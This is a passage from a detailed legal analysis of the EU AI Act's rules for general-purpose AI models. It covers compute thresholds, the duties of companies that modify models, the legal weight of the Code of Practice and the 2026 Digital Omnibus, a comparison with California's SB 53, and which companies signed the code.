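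But the broad definition favors developers that released models before 2 August 2025, because the Commission applies the extra time to comply to those models' entire lifecycle. A developer could release a model in July 2025, improve it greatly over the next year, and still have until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that released a newly trained model in September 2025 had to comply at once, even if the two models ended up equally capable. The advantage shrinks as old base models fall behind newer ones, and it disappears in August 2027.

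It is less clear how the rules apply to models still in training. The Commission wants risk assessment throughout the lifecycle, which starts with pre-training, and notification can come even earlier. Yet the Act excludes research and development before release from its scope. Orrick notes that the Commission had promised, in its questions and answers on the code, to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

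The texts fit together best if the duties depend on a plan to release the model. A company that intends to sell a model in the EU would then have to assess it during training, because the work must be finished by the time of release and some of it cannot be done afterwards. A company that trains a model purely as an experiment would have none of these duties. A developer might also plan to release a model, find during training that it is dangerous, and abandon the plan. The Commission would probably know that the model exists, because the company had notified it, but it is uncertain whether the company would still have to assess and reduce the risks of a model it keeps on its servers. The AI Office encourages informal cooperation during training and may hear of such cases that way.

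According to the Commission, using a model only inside a company can count as placing it on the market. It counts when the company could not supply its customers without the model's work, or when that work affects people's rights in the EU.

If Marlow, the fictional developer, uses an unreleased model to sort job applications in its Paris office, the model is covered because it affects people's rights. It is also covered if Marlow's customer service cannot run without it. The case is harder if Marlow's researchers use the model to write the code for its successor. Marlow could argue that this is development, which the Act excludes, and that no customer depends on the model. The Commission could answer that Marlow's next product would not exist without it.

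The Commission's argument gets stronger as more of the research depends on the model. But the Act defines placing on the market as the first *supply* of a model for distribution or use on the EU market. A company that keeps a model to itself does not obviously supply it to anyone, so a court might find that the Commission has read the word too broadly. The broad reading is better for safety, because a model can do harm before it has any customers.

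### Companies that change somebody else's model

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission limited the rule in this way because thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained. Without the limit, a small firm that fine-tuned a frontier model on its own customer emails would need a safety programme covering the risk of biological weapons.

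For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third of 3.8 × 10^25 is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company would reach this by training the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, which is a large collection of company documents, would use less than 0.01% of the original compute.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* confirms that a fallback limit applies if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

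| What the modifier knows about the 405-billion-parameter model | Limit | Extra training tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Its training compute, or enough to estimate it | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 trillion |
| Neither | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 trillion |

A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute thus has a limit about a quarter as high, so companies that plan heavy changes have a reason to ask the original developer for the figure. Orrick expects developers to reconsider their licence terms on modifications, for instance on sharing performance information. The fallback limit will probably matter most for models whose weights are public but whose developers do not reveal how much data they used. When customers fine-tune a closed model through its developer's interface, the developer keeps control of the weights, and the Commission may regard the developer as the modifier.

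A company that crosses the limit on a model with systemic risk takes on the full set of extra duties, starting with notification. For other models, it only has to document its own changes and training data and apply a copyright policy to that data. A company can also turn a model without systemic risk into one with it. If it adds 4 × 10^24 operations to the 70-billion-parameter model, it exceeds a third of the original compute (2.1 × 10^24), and the total, including the original training, passes 10^25.

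The Commission justifies a relative limit by noting that training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It accepts that few modifications reach the one-third limit today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

However, the rule can miss dangerous changes. A modifier can often remove a model's trained refusals with a tiny amount of fine-tuning, which may change its systemic risk more than trillions of tokens of extra training in French. Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that such a change makes the modifier a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure almost as a fixed rule and assures developers that most fine-tuning falls below it. The original developer of a model with public weights has to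 anticipate such tampering before release, since it can do little about it later.

If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the use of its model there, but a European company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would then have to provide documentation about training it took no part in, so it has good reason to check the licence for such an exclusion before using the model.

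### The limits of the open-source exemption

The open-source exemption relieves providers of the documentation duties and, if they are outside the EU, of the duty to appoint a representative inside it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model could not avoid any duties by releasing the model as open source.

For models below that level, the Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The developer must also publish the weights and describe the architecture and how to use the model.

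It may not charge for the model either, and the Commission counts several indirect charges:

- free academic use combined with paid commercial use
- support that users have to buy in order to get access
- hosting the model only on a site that charges for access or shows paid advertisements
- collecting users' personal data for anything other than the model's security

Developers can offer optional paid extras without losing the open-source exemption. According to Orrick, an addition since April also lets a licence restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular users. This eases a conflict between openness and safety, because a developer that prohibited the use of its model in weapons might otherwise have lost the exemption.

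### Whether compute is the right measure

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It uses compute anyway because developers can calculate it before training and without outside help, and because, according to the April draft, benchmarks were too immature to classify models reliably. A test of dangerous capabilities would more directly measure what the law is meant to address, but a company can only run it once the model exists, and poor testing would make the model look safer than it is.

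Training compute can miss dangerous models. Because training methods have improved, a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations today can do what once required many more. A small model can also learn from a large one whose training does not count toward the small model's total. Many models now improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, which adds nothing to the training total.

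The training-compute threshold can also cover harmless models. As the chairs of the code warned, many ordinary models will pass 10^25 floating-point operations as chips get cheaper.

The Act has a remedy for each kind of error, since companies can contest the label and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The companies' remedy is more likely to work. A company with a harmless model above the threshold has lawyers and a financial reason to complain. Nobody has a similar stake in reporting a dangerous model below it, so finding one depends on the Scientific Panel and on whether the AI Office has staff to look. Compute works well enough for deciding which models to examine first, but a figure under 10^25 is not evidence that a model is safe.

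The Commission is supposed to adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it, but it does not appear to have revised either threshold or the guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update of 30 July 2026, still gives 10^23 as the current indicator for general-purpose models, and that summer's amendments kept the 10^25 presumption. According to Lexis+, the Commission put the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models at the top of its list of secondary legislation for 2026. A developer whose model has just passed 10^25 therefore still has to notify the Commission and argue its case individually, even if the model is far behind the frontier.

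## August 2025: what legal effect the code and the guidelines have

Neither the code nor the guidelines are binding in the way the Act is. A company can decline to sign the code, and the guidelines only give the Commission's opinion of what the Act means. Lawyers call such texts soft law because they aren't binding but still affect how authorities and courts apply the binding rules. How much effect they have depends on a few sentences in Articles 53, 55 and 56, on older judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, and on an amendment of July 2026.

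### What the adequacy assessment did

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate. Article 56(6) required them to assess whether the code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found that the code had clear objectives and practical tools. The code had no formal performance indicators, but the Commission considered its reporting commitments adequate "for current implementation".

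The Act allowed that conclusion. Article 56(4) provides for performance indicators only "as appropriate", as slides from the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) show.

The assessment allows signatories to show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the code. According to the European Commission, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. But the Commission and the Board assessed only the text of the code, not any company's Framework or testing, so a signature does not certify anything about a particular model.

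Having assessed the code's measures as adequate, the Commission could not credibly fine a company just because one of them turned out to be weak. It would first have to change its assessment, which it can do because Article 56 requires it to keep evaluating whether the code achieves its objectives.

### Why the code gives no presumption of conformity

Article 53(4) covers the basic duties of all providers, and Article 55(2) covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The two provisions are worded almost identically. myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces the second, which offers three routes:

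| Route | What Article 55(2) gives the provider | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | The right to rely on it to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is published | The provider points to its adherence, but the Commission can still find a breach |
| Harmonised standard | A presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty | The Commission has to show that the provider does not comply |
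| Other means | Neither | The provider has to show that its own methods are adequate |

Lawyers often confuse the first two routes. Lexis+ said that following a code gives a "presumption of conformity" until formal standards are in place. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* makes the same claim about a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), published twelve days after the code, correctly states that the code provides no such presumption.

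Parliament and the Council have since confirmed this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. Recital 41 states that these codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The recital also covers the labelling code.

The difference matters less in a fining case than the table suggests. Under general principles of EU law, the Commission has to prove an infringement before it punishes a company, whether or not the company signed the code. A presumption of conformity mainly helps earlier, when the Commission is deciding whether to open a case and how much a company has to explain. A company that follows a standard can answer most questions by showing that it does, while a signatory that shows it follows the code may still have to explain why that was enough for its particular model.

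Article 55(2) requires providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code to show alternative means of compliance. Until July 2026, Article 56 used the word "approve" only for a formal act by the Commission, and the Commission never adopted such an act for this code. On a literal reading, signatories of a code that was adequate but not approved would therefore have gained nothing.

That reading makes little sense, because it would have defeated the purpose of the assessment. Recital 41 now supports the alternative, since it says providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The recital cites Article 54(2), but this is evidently a slip for Article 55(2), since Article 54(2) concerns representatives inside the EU.

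In April 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary on the Act's general-purpose AI provisions. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", so the contributors set out the strongest arguments on each side instead of always defending one reading.

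The time limit on reliance is another example. If the standards bodies publish a standard that covers only model evaluation, Article 55(2) could mean that companies may no longer use the code at all, or only that the standard replaces it for evaluation. The second reading is better, because the presumption of conformity extends only as far as the standard does, and the first would leave companies with no recognised way to show compliance with their other duties. The question is not urgent, since even the standards for high-risk systems are late.

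### When a signatory follows the code

Suppose Marlow, the fictional developer, signs the code and keeps every commitment when it releases Marlow 4. The Commission says in the guidelines it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, and that signatories will benefit from increased trust. Marlow can therefore expect officials to start from its Framework and Model Report and check whether it did what those documents describe.

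Even if Marlow followed the code, the Commission could conclude that it had breached the Act. The code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A dispute is most likely where the code leaves a choice to the company. If Marlow set its second tier for cyber offence at 30 captured networks and explained why, it might satisfy the wording of the code, but the Commission could find that it had not mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires.

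Marlow could reply that it had relied on an official assessment. EU law protects such reliance under the principle of legitimate expectations, but only where an authority has given precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. An assurance is hard to call unconditional if it comes with a warning that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The argument would be stronger for exact commitments, such as the deadlines for incident reports, than for the choice of a risk tier.

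Marlow has a better defence on fault, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider only if it infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. It is hard to call a developer negligent for carefully using a method that the Commission had found adequate. The Commission would probably do better to order Marlow to correct the problem and keep fines for companies that ignore such an order.

### When a signatory breaks the code

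The code is not a contract with the Commission, and the Act does not make it an offence to break one. To fine a signatory, the Commission has to show that the same conduct breached the Act itself. How easily it can do that depends on how close the commitment is to the wording of Article 55(1):

| Broken commitment | Nearest duty in Article 55(1) | Commission's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days | Report "without undue delay" | Good, unless the company had a reason for the delay |
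| Have independent outsiders test the model | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Uncertain, since the article does not require outsiders |
| Include five random samples from each relevant evaluation in the Model Report | None that mentions such a report | Poor, if the company supplies the samples on request |

For the first commitment, a company that promised to report within five days and took twelve would struggle to explain why that was not "undue delay". The code does not settle the term's legal meaning for a court, but it is good evidence of what the industry and the regulator thought feasible. In the third case, the Commission would do better to request the samples and act if the company refused.

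A signatory that breaks a commitment also can no longer rely on the code on that point, and has to show that it met the underlying duty in some other way. This need not be difficult if it replaced a measure with a better one. In the code's recitals, Samwald and colleagues wrote that equally good or safer methods that are more efficient merit "consideration for wider adoption", and that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. A departure from the code can therefore range from neglect to improvement, and the company's explanation in its Framework or Model Report will often help to show which it is.

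When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 also requires it to consider commitments that a provider has made in a code, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. In the guidelines, the Commission treats them as a possible reason to lower it. A reduction makes sense for a company that kept most of its commitments and failed on one, but not for a company that ignored them. Having signed the code could even count against a company that ignored it, because the signature shows that the company knew what careful developers were expected to do.

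If a provider offers specific safeguards while discussing a systemic risk with the Commission, Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make that offer binding by formal decision. Signing the code does not make its commitments binding in this way. However, a company in a dispute over a code commitment could offer the same measure again under Article 93, and the Commission could then make it binding.

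Consumer law may also give the code legal effect. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes how EU lawmakers long regarded self-regulation as a poor substitute for law, until the directive on unfair commercial practices helped to change this by giving codes legal backing. Under that directive, a trader that advertises that it is bound by a code can be found to have misled consumers if it breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in the code.

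This rule might cover an AI company that cites its signature of the code to promote its chatbot. A consumer authority would have to show that the claim was likely to influence people's decisions, such as whether to buy a subscription. That is plausible for a claim about privacy, but less so for one about random samples in a confidential report. The rule would not cover a company that never mentions the code in its marketing.

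### When a company does not sign

A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties under Article 55(1) as a signatory, but must show that its own methods are adequate. The Act does not define "adequate", prescribe a format for showing it or set a deadline for the Commission to respond. The provider does not have to wait for approval before releasing its model, but it may not know for a long time whether its methods are good enough.

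The same applies to a company that signs only part of the code. According to the European Commission's page, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

In the guidelines, the Commission says it expects non-signatories to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these meet the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* adds that the AI Office will help all providers comply, "especially" signatories.

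The gap analysis gives the code influence over companies that reject it. Using the analysis to present information is reasonable, because officials can understand a new method more quickly by comparing it with a familiar one. But if the Commission treated every gap as an infringement, the code would bind companies that had never accepted it, which would be unlawful or close to it.

A company that has not signed the code might use no outside evaluators but give an internal team, separate from its developers, the power to stop any release. The Commission should then ask whether this team finds dangerous capabilities as reliably as outside evaluators would. It might not, but the Commission should not find the company non-compliant solely because it used no outside evaluators.

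A company can also follow the whole code without signing it. Its gap analysis would then show no gaps, and the Commission would find it hard to call the measures inadequate after approving the same ones in the code. The company would give up the increased trust promised to signatories and probably any credit for commitments when the Commission sets a fine, but it could change its methods without appearing to break a promise. The legal disadvantage of refusing to sign is therefore quite small for a company with good safety practices and larger for one with worse practices.

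### When a company challenges the Commission in court

Article 96 directs the Commission to issue guidelines on implementing the Act in practice. General-purpose models were not on the article's original list of topics, but the list is open because it begins with "in particular". CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the Commission can revise its guidelines. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

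A company generally cannot ask the EU courts to annul guidelines directly, because the courts can annul only acts with binding legal effects. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2018, when it rejected Belgium's request to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling. A provider usually has to wait for a decision addressed to it, such as a fine or a refusal to accept that its model poses no systemic risk. It then has two months to challenge the decision in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. If the case concerns a fine, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase it.

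Suppose the Commission decides that Marlow placed a model on the market by using it internally to write code for the model's successor, and Marlow challenges that decision in court. The judges would interpret the Act for themselves, but the case could take years, and the challenge would not automatically suspend the decision. Marlow would have to comply in the meantime or persuade the court to grant interim relief. Many companies will therefore accept an interpretation they doubt.

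Three older judgments help to explain how much weight soft law carries in such disputes:

| Judgment | Dispute | What the Court of Justice held |
|---|---|---|
| *Grimaldi* (1989) | A worker in Belgium relied on Commission recommendations to have his hand condition recognised as an occupational disease | Recommendations create no rights that people can enforce, but national courts must take them into consideration |
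| *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) | Members of a cartel in heating pipes contested how the Commission had used its guidelines on fines | The Commission cannot depart from such guidelines in a particular case without reasons compatible with equal treatment |
| *James Elliott* (2016) | An Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed rock that had damaged a building | A harmonised standard is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it |

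*Grimaldi* concerned national courts, which will rarely deal with Chapter V because the Commission alone enforces it. They may still hear private claims. If the hospital in the earlier example sued Marlow for damages, a national judge might consult the guidelines to decide whether Marlow counted as the provider. *Grimaldi* covered formal recommendations, especially those that supplement binding EU rules. Applying it to the guidelines extends it slightly, and applying it to the code extends it further because outside experts wrote the code, although the Commission's assessment gives it some official standing.

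*Dansk Rørindustri* is more useful to companies, because the Court held that the Commission had limited its own discretion by publishing guidelines and announcing that it would follow them. Departing from them without good reason could breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. The guidelines on general-purpose models can therefore protect a company even though they cannot bind it. The Commission must justify treating Marlow more strictly than it announced, and Marlow may still argue in court that the guidelines are wrong.

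Suppose a small firm fine-tunes a large model with one per cent of the compute originally used to train it. The Commission's indicator that a firm has become a provider is one third of that compute. If the Commission fined the firm for not meeting a provider's obligations, it would have to explain why this case was different. It might succeed if the firm had deliberately removed the model's safeguards, but not if officials had simply changed their minds.

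This protection has limits. *Dansk Rørindustri* concerned the size of cartel fines, where the Commission has discretion. The meaning of "placing on the market" is a question of law, and a court is not bound by the Commission's guidelines if they get it wrong. If a court rejected the Commission's interpretation, a company that had relied on it might have to change its conduct but would have a strong case against a fine for its past conduct. The companies in *Dansk Rørindustri* also failed in their main complaint. The Court let the Commission apply new, stricter fining guidelines to earlier conduct because businesses should have foreseen that its policy might change.

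*James Elliott* raises the question of whether the Court would treat the code as part of EU law. A private body wrote the standard in that case, much as outside experts wrote the code. But the Commission requested the standard under a directive and published its reference in the Official Journal, and compliance with the standard created a presumption of conformity with the directive. The code is based on Article 56 and has been officially assessed, but complying with it creates no such presumption. The Court would probably use the code as evidence of what Article 55 means, without treating it as law in its own right.

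The judgment also shows that a future standard would give companies only limited legal protection. The Court held that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was fit for its purpose under the contract of sale. Similarly, a developer that followed a harmonised standard for AI models could still lose a private lawsuit over harm its model caused.

### What changed in July 2026

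The Act originally allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union", according to the earlier version of Article 56(6) reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. An implementing act is a binding decision that sets out how to apply a law. The Commission would have needed to follow the examination procedure, in which a committee of member state representatives votes on the draft.

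It was never quite clear what general validity would have meant. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which also uses the phrase, general validity lets a code of conduct apply across the EU without forcing companies to join. The AI code already covered the whole EU, so general validity would have needed a different effect. It might have made the code binding on everyone, including companies that had refused to sign, or it might merely have confirmed the code's official status.

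The Digital Omnibus on AI removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act before the Commission had used it for this one. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Parliament and the Council explained in recital 41 that a code with such limited legal effect did not strictly need approval by implementing act.

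The current text on the EU AI Act's *Article 56* page shows what remains:

| Rule in Article 56 | Before 27 July 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses adequacy | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Approval with general validity | Possible by implementing act | Removed |
| Common rules if no adequate code exists | Possible by implementing act | Still possible |

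The first change affects member states more than the Commission, because the Act already defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. The AI Board used to assess codes jointly with the AI Office, but now only advises. Member states also no longer vote on whether to approve a code. In return, the code can no longer become generally valid, so they have less reason to want a veto.

The remaining power, in Article 56(9), would let the Commission write binding rules for all providers if "by 2 August 2025" a code "cannot be finalised", or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The code was ready and adequate by that date. It is debatable whether the Commission could still use the power if it found the code inadequate in, say, 2028.

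The wording of the article suggests that the Commission could still act if the code were found inadequate after the deadline. The date is attached to the failure to finish a code, while the finding of inadequacy has its own "if" and no date. Recital 117, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, suggests the opposite, because it places both conditions under the phrase "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable". The article should prevail, since a recital cannot override the provision it explains. This reading is also more practical, because the Commission has to keep monitoring the code, and it would be odd if it could discover a serious failure but not act on it.

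If that is right, the Commission can still credibly threaten signatories that weaken the code in practice with common rules they could not refuse. But to impose those rules, it would have to declare all or a substantial part of the code inadequate, and companies that had kept their promises would also lose the text they relied on.

### How the disinformation code and California's law compare

The EU has made another voluntary code more enforceable without making it compulsory. In February 2025, the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code on disinformation as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. That law imposes its heaviest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as Hacker and colleagues explain. These platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditors must check whether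 a platform has kept its promises under such codes as well as whether it has met its legal duties.

Under the recitals of the Digital Services Act, if a platform turns down the Commission's invitation to take part in a code without a proper explanation, the Commission may consider this when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. Joining does not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission cannot fine a platform just for breaking the code, but it receives an outside auditor's yearly opinion on whether the platform has kept its commitments. The AI code includes outside testing of models but no comparable yearly audit of every commitment.

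California chose a different design in SB 53, a frontier AI law that its governor signed in September 2025. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Failure to follow the published framework is itself a violation, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

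| | AI code | Disinformation code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes, but it must show other adequate means | Yes, but an unexplained refusal may count against it | No, if it meets the thresholds |
| Who checks the promises? | The AI Office | Independent auditors and the Commission | The Attorney General |
| Is a broken promise punishable in itself? | No | No | Yes, for the company's own framework |

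For example, Marlow's Framework sets a limit of two on the test networks that attackers can capture when a second-tier model has its safeguards switched on. Suppose Marlow releases a model that let attackers capture four, without changing the Framework. If Marlow had published the same limit in its Californian framework, the Attorney General would only need to show that the limit was two and the result was four. The Commission would have to show that the model posed a systemic risk that Marlow had failed to mitigate, and Marlow's experts could dispute that for years.

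The advantage shifts to EU law if Marlow sets a weak limit. A company that allows 30 networks and stays below that number has complied with its own framework, so California's rule on broken promises does not help. The Commission can object to the limit itself, because Article 55 requires the company to mitigate risk regardless of what it wrote. California's approach may also encourage vague frameworks, since a promise such as "we will apply appropriate safeguards" is hard to break. The AI code discourages this by requiring measurable tiers, although only signatories have promised to define them.

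### Whether the flexibility is worth its cost

The record only modestly supports the usual argument for soft instruments, that they can change faster than laws. The experts took just over nine months to write the code, while the Omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to entry into force. However, Parliament and the Council treated part of the Omnibus as urgent, and the original Act took more than three years. The AI Office can encourage revisions of the code under Article 56(8), but that article does not oblige a company that signed the 2025 text to accept a stricter one. The code could therefore lose signatories with each serious revision.

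The stronger case for flexibility is that it lets companies use different methods at the same time. A developer that finds a better way to detect sabotage by a model can adopt it without waiting for anyone to amend a list of approved tests. This freedom is valuable while the science is immature, and a detailed regulation would make changing methods harder.

The drawback is uncertainty about what the Commission can enforce. Gardhouse and colleagues, who made this criticism of the code's safeguards, also warn that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents. This matters because many companies see a harmonised standard as the natural successor to the code. A standard would give them more certainty. But a weak standard would be worse for the public than a weak code, since the Commission would have to rebut the presumption that companies following the standard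 comply with the Act before it could take action. The EU should therefore not rush to replace the code before researchers agree on more of the tests that a standard would contain.

Parliament and the Council could remove much of the uncertainty with a smaller reform, copying the Californian rule and making it an infringement for a provider to release a model in breach of its own current Framework. Companies could still choose their methods, and the Commission would no longer have to prove that the breach was dangerous. Some companies would respond by writing looser Frameworks, so the law would also have to require measurable tiers. Until the law changes, the Commission can come closest to this result by using Article 93 to make a company's offer to respect its own limits binding.

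## Who signed, who refused and what each choice means

Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies had about three weeks to decide before their duties under the Act began to apply. The European Commission set no deadline but asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, invited all providers to sign and promised them "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, had to sign the form.

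### The announcements of July 2025

Mistral, a French developer, was the first leading AI company to commit to the code. OpenAI followed on 11 July, the day after the code appeared, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI said it would sign the code if the AI Board approved the current version, so it could still decline if member states demanded changes. It presented the code as an extension of its existing work, such as its 2023 Preparedness Framework and the reports it releases with major models. Much of the statement was about business, including data centres, ChatGPT in Estonian secondary schools and funds for European start-ups. OpenAI also said EU member states were among its largest markets, so it had an obvious commercial reason to be on good terms with the regulator.

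Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. He welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, according to the Reuters text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign.

Anthropic announced later in July that it intended to sign, and its stated reasons were the most closely tied to safety. It wrote that the code's Frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It emphasized the assessment of catastrophic risks, particularly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also wanted the rules to remain flexible, since it had revised its own policy several times in less than two years.

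Google agreed on 30 July to sign the code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it warned that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm European AI development. It also acknowledged that the final text was better than the first draft.

The code's text gives little support to the concern about approvals, because a signatory can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to respond to its Model Report. Google may have been worried about how officials would apply the code, since it said it was signing in the hope that the code "as applied" would give Europeans access to new AI tools. The concern about trade secrets has more basis. Companies can remove sensitive commercial details from the summaries they publish, but the AI Office still receives nearly everything.

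xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July. The next day, the Commission published its first list, and Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies. They included Microsoft, Amazon and IBM.

### Who is on the list now

The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, but only 21 by 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began. Eight companies were no longer listed, including Lawise, Accexible and Humane Technology, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission did not explain the change on its page. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so some may have left before enforcement. Others may never have offered a general-purpose model, since the signature form was also open to potential future providers. None of the eight was a known frontier developer, so their departure makes little difference to the safety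 rules.

The European Commission still had the same 21 names on its page in September 2026, plus xAI for one chapter. It does not identify the companies that have a model with systemic risk. The grouping below is an estimate based on the companies' best-known models:

| Model with systemic risk? | Signatories in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI (Safety and Security chapter only) |
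| Probably | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI |
| Less likely, or hard to tell from outside | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |

In October 2026, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. This fits the estimate of about seven, because the seven signatories, Meta and a few Chinese developers would make roughly ten.

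A full signature does not show that a company has such a model, because companies that neither have one nor plan to develop one may still sign the Safety and Security chapter. If they do, the European Commission expects them to specify which of their models it will cover. Signing that chapter probably has little practical effect for most of the companies in the last row. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how well the chapter covers frontier AI. It matters more whether the ten or so companies at the frontier have signed.

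### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced Meta's refusal to sign on LinkedIn. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported. He also cited a letter from 44 large European businesses asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock", and said he shared their concern that overreach would throttle AI development in Europe.

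Kaplan did not name a chapter or measure, so it is unclear whether he objected mainly to the safety rules, the copyright rules or both. But if copyright had been Meta's only objection, the company could have signed the Safety and Security chapter alone, as xAI did. Meta either objected to the safety rules too or saw a political advantage in rejecting the whole code.

The Commission maintained that the code would be the benchmark for showing compliance, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice for general-purpose AI* (2025). The code's stated purpose also contradicts Kaplan's main claim. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, quotes a description of the code as guidance that helps providers meet their obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens".

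The text does not fully support either side. The table compares some of the code's more demanding measures with the Act. The descriptions of the transparency and copyright measures follow artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary.

| Measure in the code | Nearest duty in the Act | Does the measure go further? |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Report "without undue delay" | No, it puts a number on the phrase |
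| Give companies that build on the model its documentation within 14 days of a request | Make this information available to them | Only by adding a deadline |
| Have independent outsiders test the model before release | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Yes, though a recital mentions outside testing as an option |
| Give outside researchers free access to the model after release | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Yes, the article does not mention researchers |
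| Keep web crawlers away from sites that authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers | Have a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Slightly, since few policies could justify copying such sites |
| Take technical steps against infringing outputs and handle complaints from copyright holders | Have a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Yes, the article mentions neither |

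Kaplan was right that signatories promise things the Act does not expressly require, but "far beyond the scope" is too strong. Each of these measures concerns a subject the Act already regulates, and Parliament and the Council asked for a code because the articles were so short. The claim that the code adds no burdens is also too strong. It is true legally, because nobody has to sign, but arranging outside tests and handling complaints takes work.

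His complaint about legal uncertainty is a weaker reason to refuse. The code leaves some uncertainty, but Meta has the same duties without signing and even less guidance on how to meet them. For example, signatories know that the AI Office accepts five days as a reasonable time to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while Meta has to work out for itself what the Act means by "undue delay".

### What Meta has done since

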